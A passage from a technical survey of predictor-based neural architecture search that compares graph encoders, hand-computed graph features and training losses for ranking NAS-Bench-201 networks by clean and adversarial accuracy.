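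| c | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, 0) |
| out | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

Nodes a and b started with the same features but now differ because a comes after the input and b comes after another convolution. Pooling then averages the five rows into one vector, (2.4, 1.4), which is the cell's embedding.

Removing the shortcut from in to out changes the embedding to (2.4, 1.2). Putting the 1×1 convolution first, followed by two 3×3 convolutions, gives (2.2, 1.4). The six equivalent fillings all get (2.4, 1.4), so the encoder separates the two cells that were equally far from the original under one-hot encoding.

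Each layer moves information across one connection. After the first layer, the output node has received features from in, b and c, but a's features reach it only in the second layer. The longest path in a converted NAS-Bench-201 cell has four connections, running from the input through three operations to the output, so four layers are enough to carry information along it.

Many graph convolutions average the neighbours' features instead of summing them. This can hide the number of branches, since the average of two identical branches is the same as one branch alone, while their sum is twice as large. Dudziak and colleagues found that their predictor worked better without the scaling that turns sums into averages.

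### BRP-NAS, the standard graph encoder

The encoder in BRP-NAS stacks four of these layers, each with 600 numbers per node. It adds a "global" node connected to all the others and uses that node's final features as the embedding, instead of averaging over the nodes. A NAS-Bench-201 cell therefore has nine nodes (six operations, input, output and global). Each node starts with a one-hot vector of length six, which covers the three operations that remain after the simplification and the input, output and global nodes. A single linear layer turns the 600-number embedding into a prediction.

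The global node helps when labels are scarce. With 190 labelled NAS-Bench-101 architectures, Ning and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of 0.53 for a graph convolution network with a global node and 0.40 for one that averaged the nodes.

The four layers of BRP-NAS contain about 1.08 million weights (6 × 600 in the first, and 600 × 600 in each of the others), but there are often only a few hundred labels to train them on. One remedy is to pretrain the encoder on a quantity that can be calculated from the architecture. Dudziak and colleagues used the number of arithmetic operations that each network performs. With 100 accuracy labels, this raised the share of clean-accuracy predictions within 1% of the true value from 27.5% to 32.3%, close to the 34.6% that the encoder reached with 200 labels and no pretraining. The same method should work for robust accuracy, because it doesn't depend on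 what the labels measure.

### GATES, which treats operations as gates

A graph convolution handles an operation as a label on a node and adds it to the labels of neighbouring nodes. In a real network, an operation transforms the data that reaches it. The GATES encoder of Ning and colleagues imitates this. It places a learned vector at the cell's input and passes it along the edges to the output. An operation $o$ changes the vector $x_{\text{in}}$ that reaches it into

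$$x_{\text{out}} = m \odot (x_{\text{in}} W_x), \qquad m = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{EMB}(o)\,W_o\big).$$

Here EMB($o$) is a learned vector for the type of operation, and $W_x$ and $W_o$ are learned matrices. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $m$ therefore acts as a gate that lets through nearly everything when it is close to 1 and nearly nothing when it is close to 0. Where several edges meet, GATES adds the vectors, just as the network adds its data. The vector at the output node is the embedding, so there is no pooling step.

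For the example cell, suppose that the input vector is (1, 1), that $W_x$ changes nothing, and that the gates are (0.8, 0.5) for a 3×3 convolution and (0.5, 0.9) for a 1×1 convolution. A skip connection passes everything and zeroize passes nothing. Then:

- node 1 holds (0.8, 0.5)
- node 2 holds (0.8 × 0.8, 0.5 × 0.5) = (0.64, 0.25)
- node 3 holds (1, 1) + (0.5 × 0.8, 0.9 × 0.5) + (0.64, 0.25) = (2.04, 1.70)

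The cell in which the 1×1 convolution comes first gets (1.80, 1.90). A learned $W_x$ would also mix the two entries between operations, so a 3×3 convolution followed by a 1×1 convolution would give a different result from the reverse order.

Multiplication suits architecture graphs better than neighbour averaging because it makes an operation's effect depend on what reaches it. If edge 0→1 of the example carried zeroize, node 1 would hold (0, 0), and the two convolutions after it would contribute nothing to the embedding. This matches the real network, where they would receive no data. A graph convolution would still add their labels to the total unless they were removed from the graph first. GATES also needs no conversion, because its formula applies to operations on both edges and nodes.

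The encoder's depth also fits this interpretation. Each GATES layer moves the vector one edge further, and the longest path in NAS-Bench-201 has three edges. Ning and colleagues found that three or more layers work well on that benchmark.

The table compares GATES with three other encoders on NAS-Bench-201, giving Kendall's tau for 7,812 test encodings. All four were trained with the same ranking loss to predict clean accuracy.

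| Encoder | 78 labels | 781 labels | 7,813 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of six operations, plain neural network | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| List of six operations, LSTM (a network that reads the list in order) | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Graph convolution on the converted cell | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GATES | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

GATES with 78 labels does about as well as the LSTM with ten times as many. The team did not merge duplicate cells before splitting the data, which inflates the scores in the right-hand column. With only 78 labels, few test cells have a duplicate in the training set, so GATES's large lead in the left-hand column is probably real.

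Ning and colleagues also tested whether renumbering a cell's nodes changes the prediction. They took 36,064 seven-node cells from NAS-Bench-101 and generated every equivalent version, 116,102 in total. Within each group of equivalent cells, the scores from GATES and from a graph convolution agreed, apart from rounding errors. The plain network's scores varied within groups, and its tau fell from 0.51 to 0.47 when the duplicates were included.

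On NAS-Bench-201, whether two cells are equivalent often depends on their skip connections as well as on how their nodes are numbered. GATES gives such cells the same encoding only if a skip connection passes its vector on unchanged. The published formula doesn't guarantee this, because a sigmoid's output is always below 1 and $W_x$ alters the vector at every operation.

*Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* feeds GATES embeddings into the predictor that helps guide its search for robust architectures.

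### What TA-GATES adds

GATES uses one embedding for every 3×3 convolution, wherever it sits. Ning, Zhou and colleagues, in *TA-GATES* (2022), point out that two convolutions of the same type learn different weights and end up computing different functions. Their encoder therefore adjusts each operation's embedding to its surroundings, in a loop that resembles training:

1. A forward pass sends a vector from input to output, as in GATES.
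2. A small neural network converts the result into a new vector, and a backward pass sends that vector from output to input along the reversed edges.
3. For each operation, another small network reads the current embedding and the information from both passes, and computes a change. The encoder adds one tenth of this change to the embedding.

After a fixed number of rounds, the output of the last forward pass is the architecture's embedding. The loop uses no images or actual network weights. In the example cell, the convolutions a and b start with the same embedding but get different ones after the first round, because a is next to the input and feeds two operations, while b feeds only one node.

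The loop can't distinguish operations whose surroundings are identical. For example, a cell that applies two parallel 3×3 convolutions to its input and adds the results has twice as many weights as a cell that applies one convolution and adds the result to itself, but GATES gives both cells the same embedding. Repeated updates don't help because the parallel convolutions always receive the same change. The default version of TA-GATES distinguishes them by building the real network with random weights and computing five scores for each operation. This makes it partly a zero-cost proxy, so it no longer relies on structure alone. Adding random noise to the embeddings is an alternative that doesn't require building the network.

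On NAS-Bench-201 with 78 labels, tau for clean accuracy is 0.757 for GATES, 0.767 for the loop alone, 0.769 with noise and 0.773 with the default scores. The gain from structure alone is thus about 0.01, which is less than the standard deviation of GATES's results between runs (0.017). The gain is probably real, because the loop alone beats GATES at all twelve combinations of benchmark and label count tested. The number of rounds may not matter much either, since *On Latency Predictors for Neural Architecture Search* (2024) varied it for predictors of running speed and found no consistent trend.

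### Newer encoders with attention

Most recent encoders use attention, the mechanism behind transformers. For each node, the encoder computes a weight for every other node from the features of both, then takes the weighted average of the other nodes' features. Information can cross the whole graph in one layer, but plain attention ignores the edges, so designers have to add information about them.

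*NN-Former* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by restricting which nodes each part of the attention covers. For a given node, one part covers only the nodes it feeds, and another only the nodes that feed it. The remaining two cover its "siblings", the nodes that share a source or a destination with it. In the example cell, b and c are siblings in both senses, since a feeds both and both feed the output. After the attention step, NN-Former applies graph convolutions in both directions along the edges.

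With 156 labels on NAS-Bench-201, NN-Former reaches a tau of 0.804, against 0.660 for an earlier transformer called NAR-Former. With 1,563 labels the order reverses, at 0.890 and 0.901. Xu and colleagues credit the siblings, but their own tests on NAS-Bench-101 with 172 labels don't support that for accuracy:

| Attention | Second step | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes | Ordinary | 0.460 |
| Neighbours and siblings | Ordinary | 0.654 |
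| All nodes | Graph convolutions in both directions | 0.766 |
| Neighbours and siblings | Graph convolutions in both directions | 0.765 |

Once the graph convolutions are in place, restricting the attention makes no difference. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the graph convolutions, which BRP-NAS already had in a simpler form. The restricted attention did help predict running speed.

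*CARL* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) changes how the encoder learns from few labels. In a small sample, an unimportant feature may happen to occur mostly in good architectures, and the predictor treats it as a cause of their performance. CARL uses graph convolutions to split each architecture's embedding into a critical part and a redundant part. During training, it combines each critical part with redundant parts from other architectures and requires the predicted ranking to stay correct. With 78 labels on NAS-Bench-201, its tau is 0.656, compared with 0.590 for NAR-Former. *From Regression to Inference* (2026) also found that, of the predictors it compared, CARL had the highest tau on all three image datasets.

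*DTA-GT* (Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) preserves the direction of the edges at every stage. It first describes each node by its operation type, its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, and the lengths of the longest paths from the input to the node and from the node to the output. It then adds coordinates from a magnetic Laplacian, a matrix that represents direction with complex numbers. At one setting, an edge from $u$ to $v$ contributes $i/2$ in one direction and $-i/2$ in the other. The ordinary Laplacian has the same number in both places, so it is identical for a graph and its reverse. Six attention parts then cover the same relations as in NN-Former, plus all nodes further along or further back on a path.

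In their tests with 156 labels on NAS-Bench-201, tau drops from 0.802 to 0.722 when the encoder ignores edge direction. Removing only the edge counts and path lengths from the starting features lowers tau about as much, to 0.720.

Zeng and colleagues report that DTA-GT beats every competitor, but that result depends on which scores we use for NN-Former. With 156 labels, they measured a tau of 0.740 for NN-Former, well below the 0.804 that Xu and colleagues originally reported. If we use the original scores, the two encoders tie at 156 labels, and DTA-GT leads only with 469 or more. On NAS-Bench-101, NN-Former's original scores are higher than DTA-GT's at all four label counts.

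The following table collects the reported scores on NAS-Bench-201 with small numbers of labels.

| Encoder | Labels | Tau, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GATES | 78 | 0.740 and 0.757 (two papers) |
| TA-GATES, loop only | 78 | 0.767 |
| CARL | 78 | 0.656 |
| CARL | 156 | 0.697 |
| NN-Former | 156 | 0.804 (own paper), 0.740 (Zeng and colleagues) |
| DTA-GT | 156 | 0.802 |

The papers differ in their test sets and training details, so small gaps between rows mean little. GATES with 78 labels still scores higher than CARL with 156, although CARL is five years newer. The papers on NN-Former, CARL and DTA-GT leave GATES out of their NAS-Bench-201 comparisons, which may make recent progress look larger than it is.

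All of these gains are for clean accuracy. They will probably carry over to adversarially trained networks, which rank nearly the same by clean accuracy as by accuracy under PGD, but they are weak evidence about normally trained networks under a strong attack.

### Hand-computed graph features

The alternative to learning an embedding is to choose its entries by hand. The neural graph features of Kadlecová and colleagues, or GRAF, are a list of simple properties of the cell:

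- how often each operation occurs
- the length of the shortest path from input to output
- the length of the longest such path
- the number of edges leaving the input, and the number entering the output
- the average numbers of edges entering and leaving the nodes in between

Apart from the operation counts, each property appears many times, once for every subset of the operations, and counts only edges that carry an operation in that subset. The shortest path over skip connections alone shows whether the input has a direct shortcut to the output, for example, and the longest path over convolutions measures depth. Here are some of the features of the example cell:

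| Feature | Operations that count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of occurrences | 3×3 convolution | 2 |
| Number of occurrences | Skip connection | 2 |
| Shortest path | Skip connection | 1 (0→3) |
| Shortest path | Both convolutions | 2 (0→1→3) |
| Longest path | 3×3 convolution, skip connection | 3 (0→1→2→3) |
| Edges leaving the input | 3×3 convolution | 1 |
| Edges entering the output | Skip connection | 2 |
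| Average number of edges leaving nodes 1 and 2 | Both convolutions | 1 |

The regression model is then usually a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Computing the features takes well under a second per network.

Many of the features overlap. Kadlecová and colleagues removed every feature that a linear formula could reproduce exactly from the others, which left 72 for NAS-Bench-201. A forest with only these features did worse than one with the full list. The redundant features therefore help, perhaps because a decision tree can't easily add features together.

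GRAF distinguishes some cells that GATES encodes identically. For example, it counts two 3×3 convolutions in a cell that runs two in parallel, but only one in a cell that adds the result of a single convolution twice. However, GRAF can give different features to equivalent cells, because it counts a skip connection as a step in a path. Swapping the operations on edges 1→2 and 1→3 of the example shortens the longest path over 3×3 convolutions and skip connections from 3 to 2, although the cell still computes the same function. This is another reason to keep only one filling of each distinct cell on NAS-Bench-201.

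Published comparisons between GRAF and graph encoders rarely test the structural features alone. Kadlecová and colleagues found that their method beat TA-GATES with small training samples, but that version also used zero-cost proxies. They consider it a major drawback that their method needs proxies to get its best results. Robustness prediction is a partial exception, where a random forest using only GRAF and one-hot features did slightly better than BRP-NAS.

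### Choosing between encoders

With few labels, an encoder needs as much built-in knowledge of networks as possible. In the GATES comparison above, the gap between the best and worst encoders shrinks from 0.64 with 78 labels to 0.06 with 7,813. A project with several thousand labels could use almost any encoder on NAS-Bench-201, but it would already have labelled most of the distinct cells and would hardly need a predictor. For a few dozen or a few hundred labels, GATES and GRAF are the obvious candidates. Both are simple enough to test on the same held-out networks, which is a better guide than comparing scores from different papers.

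Encoders that use the graph, or at least the order of the operations, work better in larger search spaces. NAS-Bench-301 covers about $10^{18}$ architectures, each with two different cells. In the TA-GATES experiments on this benchmark, boosted decision trees given a flattened description of the architecture reached a tau of only 0.35 with 2,948 labels, compared with 0.76 for GATES. An LSTM also reached 0.76, so a list can be enough if the model processes it in order. Kadlecová and colleagues found that BRP-NAS matched or beat their random forest on NAS-Bench-301 at every sample size. GRAF also needs new features for search spaces that are not built from cells, and the number of operation subsets doubles with each added operation.

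NN-Former takes about 0.8 hours to train on one graphics card. Producing a single label by adversarial training takes longer, 1.8 GPU hours, though on an older card. The predictor's training time therefore matters mainly when a search refits it after every few new labels, and a random forest is then much more convenient.

GRAF is clearly more useful than a learned embedding, whose entries have no individual meaning, for learning why some architectures are more robust. Each GRAF feature describes a known property of the architecture, and one can measure how much it contributes to the forest's predictions. For example, one feature counts the 3×3 convolutions leaving the input. Among Jung and colleagues' 408 equal-sized networks, the most robust tend to place their two 3×3 convolutions in sequence, which makes this count at most 1. The count is 2 when both convolutions start at the input.

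## Training the regression head

The simplest regression head is a single linear layer, as in BRP-NAS. For an embedding $z$ with 600 entries, it computes

$$\hat y = w\cdot z + b,$$

where training sets the 600 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$. A linear head can't make the effect of one entry depend on another. A small multilayer perceptron can, because it first passes the embedding through hidden layers with a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search*, put a three-layer perceptron on top of four graph convolution layers. The choice probably matters little with a learned encoder, since training adjusts the encoder and the head together and can shape the embedding to suit a linear layer.

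### Trees on fixed features

Hand-computed features such as GRAF don't adapt during training, so the head has to model all the interactions among them, which decision trees do well. A tree sorts the labelled networks into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cell has more than one 3×3 convolution. For a new architecture, it predicts the average label of the group that architecture falls into. A random forest grows many trees on random resamples of the labelled networks and averages their predictions. Boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

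Kadlecová and colleagues used forests with the default settings of the scikit-learn software library. They also tried a boosted model with 10,000 trees and a learning rate of 0.01, so only 1% of each tree's fitted correction is applied. In one comparison on clean accuracy, they fitted each model 200 times, on samples of 46 to 935 networks. In total, the forests took 4.9 minutes and the boosted trees 42.7 minutes on an ordinary processor, while TA-GATES took 37.65 hours on a graphics card.

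Because a random forest averages labels, it cannot predict an accuracy above the highest one in its training set. If the best of 32 labelled networks reaches 45% under PGD and the search space contains networks that reach 48%, the forest will underestimate their accuracy, although it may still rank them first. A linear head can predict accuracies above the training maximum, but it can also predict values below 0% or above 100%.

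### Squared error and the pairwise hinge loss

Training needs a loss that measures how bad the predictions are. The usual choice for a regression is the squared error,

$$L_{\text{SE}} = \sum_{i}\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of network $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the prediction. The pairwise hinge loss looks only at the order of the networks:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\; a-(\hat y_i-\hat y_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(y_i-y_j)\big).$$

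A pair adds nothing to this loss if the predictor ranks the two networks correctly and separates their scores by at least a margin $a$. Otherwise the loss grows with the size of the mistake. Ji and colleagues set $a$ to 0.5.

The two losses can disagree about which predictor is better. Here are three networks with their measured accuracies under PGD and the outputs of two predictors, P and Q:

| Network | Measured | P | Q |
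|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 47% | 58% |
| B | 47% | 48% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 45% |

The squared error of P is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and that of Q is 100 + 64 + 25 = 189. But P ranks B above A, so its Kendall's tau is 0.33, while Q ranks all three correctly and has a tau of 1. With a margin of 0.5 points, P's hinge loss is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, all from the pair A and B. Q's hinge loss is 0 because it separates the pairs by 3, 13 and 10 points.

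A predictor that fitted every label perfectly would also rank the networks correctly, so the two goals conflict only when the fit is imperfect. Squared error then gives more weight to reducing large errors than to ordering networks with similar accuracies. Suppose two excellent networks differ by 0.3 points and the predictor swaps their accuracies. The swap adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 to the loss. A prediction that is 5 points off for a single poor network adds 25, as much as about 139 such swaps.

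The hinge loss uses the same margin for two networks that differ by 0.1 points as for two that differ by ten, so the head also trains on pairs whose measured order is mostly chance. One remedy is to leave out pairs whose labels differ by less than the noise between training runs.

### When an order is enough

The regression head only needs to rank architectures correctly if the researcher will measure the finalists anyway. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* trains some random networks, fits a regression to their accuracies, scores a large number of new architectures, and then trains and validates the top K. It uses the predictions only to select those K, and the final choice depends on their measured accuracy. Ranking is also enough for a search that balances clean and robust accuracy by keeping every architecture that no other beats on both, because each comparison involves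 one measure at a time.

Some decisions require calibrated predictions, meaning predicted accuracies that match the measured ones on average. Examples are checking whether a network meets a minimum, such as 45% accuracy under PGD, and ranking networks by a weighted sum, such as clean accuracy plus twice the robust accuracy. In a weighted sum, stretching one of the scales can change which network ranks first. A head trained with a ranking loss can still be used if the researcher fits an increasing curve from its scores to the measured accuracies of held-out labelled networks. This converts the scores to percentages without changing the networks' order.

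### Which loss finds the best networks

Ji and colleagues compared eight losses on 13 tasks. One task comes from NAS-Bench-101, three from NAS-Bench-201, four from each of the two search spaces in TransNAS-Bench-101 (a benchmark with several kinds of vision task), and one from NAS-Bench-Graph, which contains networks for graph data. The labelled samples were small, with about 424 networks from NAS-Bench-101 (0.1%), 156 from NAS-Bench-201 (1%), and about 12 from the cell-based TransNAS-Bench-101 space (0.3%). The team tuned the learning rate for each loss and averaged results over 30 runs.

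| Family | Losses | What they penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Squared error | Distance from the measured accuracy, equally for all networks |
| Pairwise ranking | Hinge, logistic, squared error plus a pairwise term | Mistakes in the comparison of two networks |
| Listwise ranking | ListMLE | Departures from the measured order of the whole list |
| Weighted | EW, MAPE, WARP | Mistakes on accurate networks more than on poor ones |

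MAPE, which *BANANAS* introduced, shows how the weighting works. It divides each error by the network's distance from the best accuracy in the space, $y^*$:

$$L_{\text{MAPE}} = \sum_i \frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{y^*-y_i}.$$

If the best accuracy is 50%, an error of one point adds 0.5 to the loss for a network at 48% and 0.1 for a network at 40%. WARP applies similar weights to pairs. For each network, it draws others at random until it finds one that the predictor has ranked in the wrong order relative to the first. It penalises the mistake more if the search was short, because a short search suggests the network is far from its correct rank.

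The weighted losses were best at picking out the top networks in every search space, with MAPE best on NAS-Bench-201 and WARP best on the others. The ranking losses consistently gave the highest Kendall's tau over the whole space, and the hinge loss was among the best of them. Squared error was bad at picking out the top networks in most spaces, and adding a pairwise term to it gave results between those of regression and ranking.

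The best loss also depends on the predictor. The next table gives results for clean CIFAR-10 accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 with 156 labels. Lower is better in the fourth column.

| Predictor | Loss | Precision, top 0.5% | Best true rank in top 10 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Squared error | 4.4% | 251 | 0.43 |
| | Hinge | 22.2% | 24 | 0.65 |
| | ListMLE | 24.2% | 23 | 0.66 |
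| | WARP | 9.4% | 113 | 0.43 |
| Transformer (PINAT) | Squared error | 8.6% | 147 | 0.62 |
| | Hinge | 29.3% | 8 | 0.67 |
| | ListMLE | 23.6% | 22 | 0.68 |
| | WARP | 38.7% | 4 | 0.65 |

For the transformer, replacing squared error with WARP raises tau by only 0.03, but it improves the true rank of the best network in the predicted top ten from about 147th to about 4th. Tau alone therefore understates how much the choice of loss matters. WARP helps the perceptron much less, which Ji and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

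Weighted losses also do worse when labels are extremely scarce. The best networks in a tiny sample may be mediocre, and the loss then puts its largest weights on the wrong examples. On NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-Graph, the top networks found with WARP were poor when samples were smallest. Similarly, on a harder test with 200 architectures that each differed by one operation or edge from a good one, the hinge and logistic losses did best with few labels, and MAPE with more.

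Ji and colleagues therefore suggest switching losses during a search. On NAS-Bench-201, they use the hinge loss until the search has 40 labels, then MAPE until it has 100. Switching adds little to the gain from a ranking loss alone. On NAS-Bench-101, with 150 labels, the average test error of the network found was 6.06% with squared error, 5.83% with the hinge loss, and 5.80% with a switch from a ranking loss to WARP. Another reason to start with the hinge loss is that it trains much faster than WARP. In the supplement to *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search*, training a predictor on 156 labels took 90 seconds with the hinge loss, 381 with WARP, and 79 with squared error.

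None of the 13 tasks in this study involved an attack, and all the image classification targets were clean accuracies. Like the encoder comparisons, the findings are a better guide to adversarially trained networks than to normally trained ones. Clean accuracies in NAS-Bench-201 cluster near the top, where squared error does badly. Accuracies under PGD at 1/255 are more spread out, so squared error may be less of a disadvantage there.

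When MAPE is used with robust labels, $y^*$ needs to be chosen carefully. On DARTS, a large search space whose best accuracy nobody knows, Ji and colleagues set $y^*$ close to 100%. This is a reasonable guess for clean CIFAR-10 accuracy, but not for accuracy under PGD at 1/255, which peaks at 58.85% after ordinary training. Setting $y^*$ to 58.85% makes an error on a network at 58% count 21 times as much as one on a network at 41%, while setting it to 100% reduces that ratio to 1.4 and nearly removes the weighting. A value slightly above the best label measured so far is a better choice.

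### One attack or several

A project often has labels for several attacks and budgets, and there are three ways to predict them.

The simplest design is to train a separate predictor for each combination of attack and budget. Kadlecová and colleagues did this for FGSM and PGD at three budgets each, with both random forests and BRP-NAS, so this design has been tested the most on robust accuracy. Its drawback is that each predictor learns about the architectures from scratch.

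The alternative is one predictor with several outputs. In a neural predictor, the outputs share the encoder. With a 600-entry embedding and a linear head, each additional output adds only 601 parameters. In a random forest, each tree uses the same splits for all targets, and each leaf stores one average per target. Kadlecová and colleagues tested forests that predict clean accuracy and one robust accuracy together, and *ProARD* also predicts both. The joint forests reached higher tau values, but these are close to the average of the separate scores for clean and robust accuracy, so they don't show that learning one target helps with the other.

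When the head has several outputs and accuracies vary by 30 points at one budget but 3 points at another, the first contributes about 100 times as much to the squared error. Dividing each target by its standard deviation evens this out, but it also magnifies labels that are mostly noise, such as PGD accuracies at 8/255 after ordinary training. Such labels are better left out.

The third design gives the head the budget as an extra input, so that it computes $\hat y = h(z,\varepsilon)$. Each network then supplies one training example per budget, so 1,024 trained networks and seven PGD budgets yield 7,168 examples. This head could estimate accuracy at an unmeasured budget, such as 1.5/255. The designer could also prevent its predictions from rising with the budget, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. As with duplicate cells, all examples from one network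 must stay on the same side of the training-test split.

*Arch-Graph* (2022) uses a similar idea for transfer between tasks, including a numerical description of the task in the predictor's input. The design appears to be untested for attack budgets.

### A complete recipe

Kadlecová and colleagues trained BRP-NAS on robust accuracies with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 4 graph convolution layers, 600 units each |
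| Head | One linear layer |
| Dropout (share of units switched off at random in each step) | 0.002 |
| Optimizer | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0004, reduced when progress stalls for 10 epochs |
| Weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) | 0.00005 |
| Length of training | 128 epochs |
| Batch size | 1 with 32 labels, 16 with 128 or 1,024 labels |

The team used BRP-NAS as a regressor to make it comparable with the forests, though it can also predict which of two architectures is better. They held back no validation networks and didn't stop training early, which left every label available for training. They trained for 128 epochs because early stopping had usually ended preliminary runs at about that point.

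With 32 labels, the team saw much worse results with a batch size of 16 than with a batch size of 1, likely because larger batches mean fewer weight updates. Over 128 epochs, batches of 16 give only 256 updates, while batches of 1 give 4,096. With 128 labels, the two batch sizes worked equally well.

| Labels | Fast card | Slow card |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 128 | 40 seconds | 70 seconds |
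| 1,024 | 3 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

These times cover one training and test run on NAS-Bench-201. The fast card is an NVIDIA A100, and the slow ones are a GTX 1080 Ti and, for 1,024 labels, a Tesla T4. Random forests are much faster. The team's 18,000 forest runs on robustness labels, split evenly across the three sample sizes, averaged 0.1 to 1.9 seconds each.

The head can also take extra features. Kadlecová and colleagues standardized GRAF features or zero-cost scores and appended them to the embedding before the linear layer. This helped little on the robustness tasks, except with the smallest budget and the fewest labels.

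### Stretching scarce labels

Ranking losses get many training examples from few labels, since 100 labelled networks form 4,950 pairs. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2025) presents this as a way of expanding the training set, and counts each pair in both orders. However, the pairs are not independent, because they all come from the same 100 measurements, and one bad label affects 99 pairs.

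Zero-cost proxies are an obvious source of new information. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Prediction-powered Neural Architecture Search*, combines a small set of architectures that have measured labels with a large set that have only proxy scores. The method, PPNAS, adds pairs from the large set, ordered by proxy score, to the training examples for a ranking predictor.

Many of these orders are wrong, and the errors follow a pattern. Kadlecová and colleagues examined nwot, a proxy that counts the linear regions into which an untrained network divides its inputs. On NAS-Bench-201, its scores cluster by number of convolutions and rise with that number. A predictor trained on the raw pairs would therefore learn that more convolutions are better, even where that is false. The errors are worst among the top-ranked networks. *ZAPS* (2026) found that, of thirteen proxies, nwot had the highest Spearman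 correlation with accuracy (0.775), but none of the 200 networks it ranked highest were in the true top 100.

PPNAS corrects the bias with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few real measurements with many cheap predictions. Let $U$ be the pairs with only proxy scores and $P$ the pairs with labels. Write $\ell(p,s)$ for the ranking loss on pair $p$ when the target order is $s$, with $s_p$ for the measured order and $\tilde s_p$ for the proxy's order. In its basic form, the corrected loss is

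$$L=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{p\in U}\ell(p,\tilde s_p)\;+\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\ell(p,s_p)-\ell(p,\tilde s_p)\big].$$

The first sum is the loss on the large set, including the effect of the proxy's mistakes. Each labelled pair has both a proxy order and a measured order, so the second sum estimates how much those mistakes distort the loss and subtracts this distortion. If the labelled networks are a random sample of the space, the proxy terms cancel on average, leaving the loss that would result if every pair had a measured label.

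As a simpler example of the same calculation, suppose we want to know how often the network with more convolutions is the more robust of a pair. The proxy ranks that network as more robust in 90% of the unlabelled pairs. It does so in 88% of the labelled pairs, but that network is the more robust one in only 60% of them when measured. The correction is 60 − 88 = −28 points, so the estimate is 90 − 28 = 62%. The small labelled set corrects the proxy's bias, and the large unlabelled set makes the estimate more precise.

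Feuerriegel reports state-of-the-art search results when few architectures can be evaluated. The proxies supply training pairs and need not be inputs, so the trained predictor can score a new architecture from its graph alone. The correction has two limits for robust accuracy. It relies on random sampling, so a search that labels mainly promising candidates would need to reweight the pairs. It also averages over all pairs, and a random sample of 100 of the 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 architectures includes only one or two of the best 100. The correction may therefore fix the proxy's general bias toward convolutions but not its ranking of the best networks.

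*FENAS* (2026) instead feeds the proxy scores to the predictor as inputs, and reaches a tau of 0.731 for clean CIFAR-10 accuracy with 156 labels on NAS-Bench-201. GATES reached about the same tau with 78 labels and no proxies, although on a different test set. *Searching with Sparse Histories* (2026) trains the predictor first on proxy scores and then on real labels, so errors in the proxies do less harm. Zhang and colleagues pretrain without proxies or labels. They group architectures by how information flows through them, and train the encoder to give similar embeddings to members of the same group.

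Labels can also come from a supernet or from shortened training, which take less compute than training every network fully. *RANK-NOSH* (2021) trains a pool of networks for different numbers of epochs, so that weak candidates use little compute, and learns from pairs of them. Before using shortened training to get adversarial accuracy labels, a researcher should check on a few fully trained networks that the early ranking holds.

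## How well the predictions rank networks

Kadlecová and colleagues ran the fullest test of predicting robust accuracy from structure alone. They predicted the CIFAR-10 accuracy of normally trained NAS-Bench-201 networks under FGSM and PGD attacks at three small perturbation sizes, using 32, 128 or 1,024 labelled networks to fit the predictor. They scored the predicted rankings with Kendall's tau, averaged over 50 repetitions.

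These are the average scores of BRP-NAS, the graph network with four convolution layers:

| Target | 32 labels | 128 labels | 1,024 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| FGSM, 0.1/255 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| FGSM, 0.5/255 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| FGSM, 1/255 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| PGD, 0.1/255 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| PGD, 0.5/255 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

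With 1,024 labels, BRP-NAS orders 90% of network pairs correctly for clean accuracy and 84% for PGD at 1/255. With 32 labels, the share for PGD falls to 60.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The scores at 0.1/255 are almost identical to those for clean accuracy because the labels at that budget nearly match clean accuracy. Those scores are therefore very weak evidence of how well BRP-NAS predicts robustness.

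Results from 32 labels also vary a lot between draws. For PGD at 1/255 the standard deviation is 0.06, so a single run could easily score 0.15 or 0.27. The average over 50 runs is accurate to about 0.01.

Duplicate cells may inflate the scores in the right-hand column. When Kadlecová and colleagues removed networks with unreachable branches for a comparison with TA-GATES, 9,445 encodings remained. Only 6,466 architectures are distinct, so the set must contain duplicates. If the robustness tests used the same set, each duplicate of a test network had about a one in nine chance of being among 1,024 training networks, compared with about one in 300 for 32 training networks.

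### Simple features need fewer labels

The same team trained random forests on several descriptions of each network. The next table compares them with BRP-NAS for PGD at 1/255 and gives the share of correctly ordered pairs in brackets.

| Predictor | 32 labels | 128 labels | 1,024 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRP-NAS | 0.21 (60.5%) | 0.37 (68.5%) | 0.68 (84%) |
| Forest, one-hot encoding | 0.19 (59.5%) | 0.31 (65.5%) | 0.51 (75.5%) |
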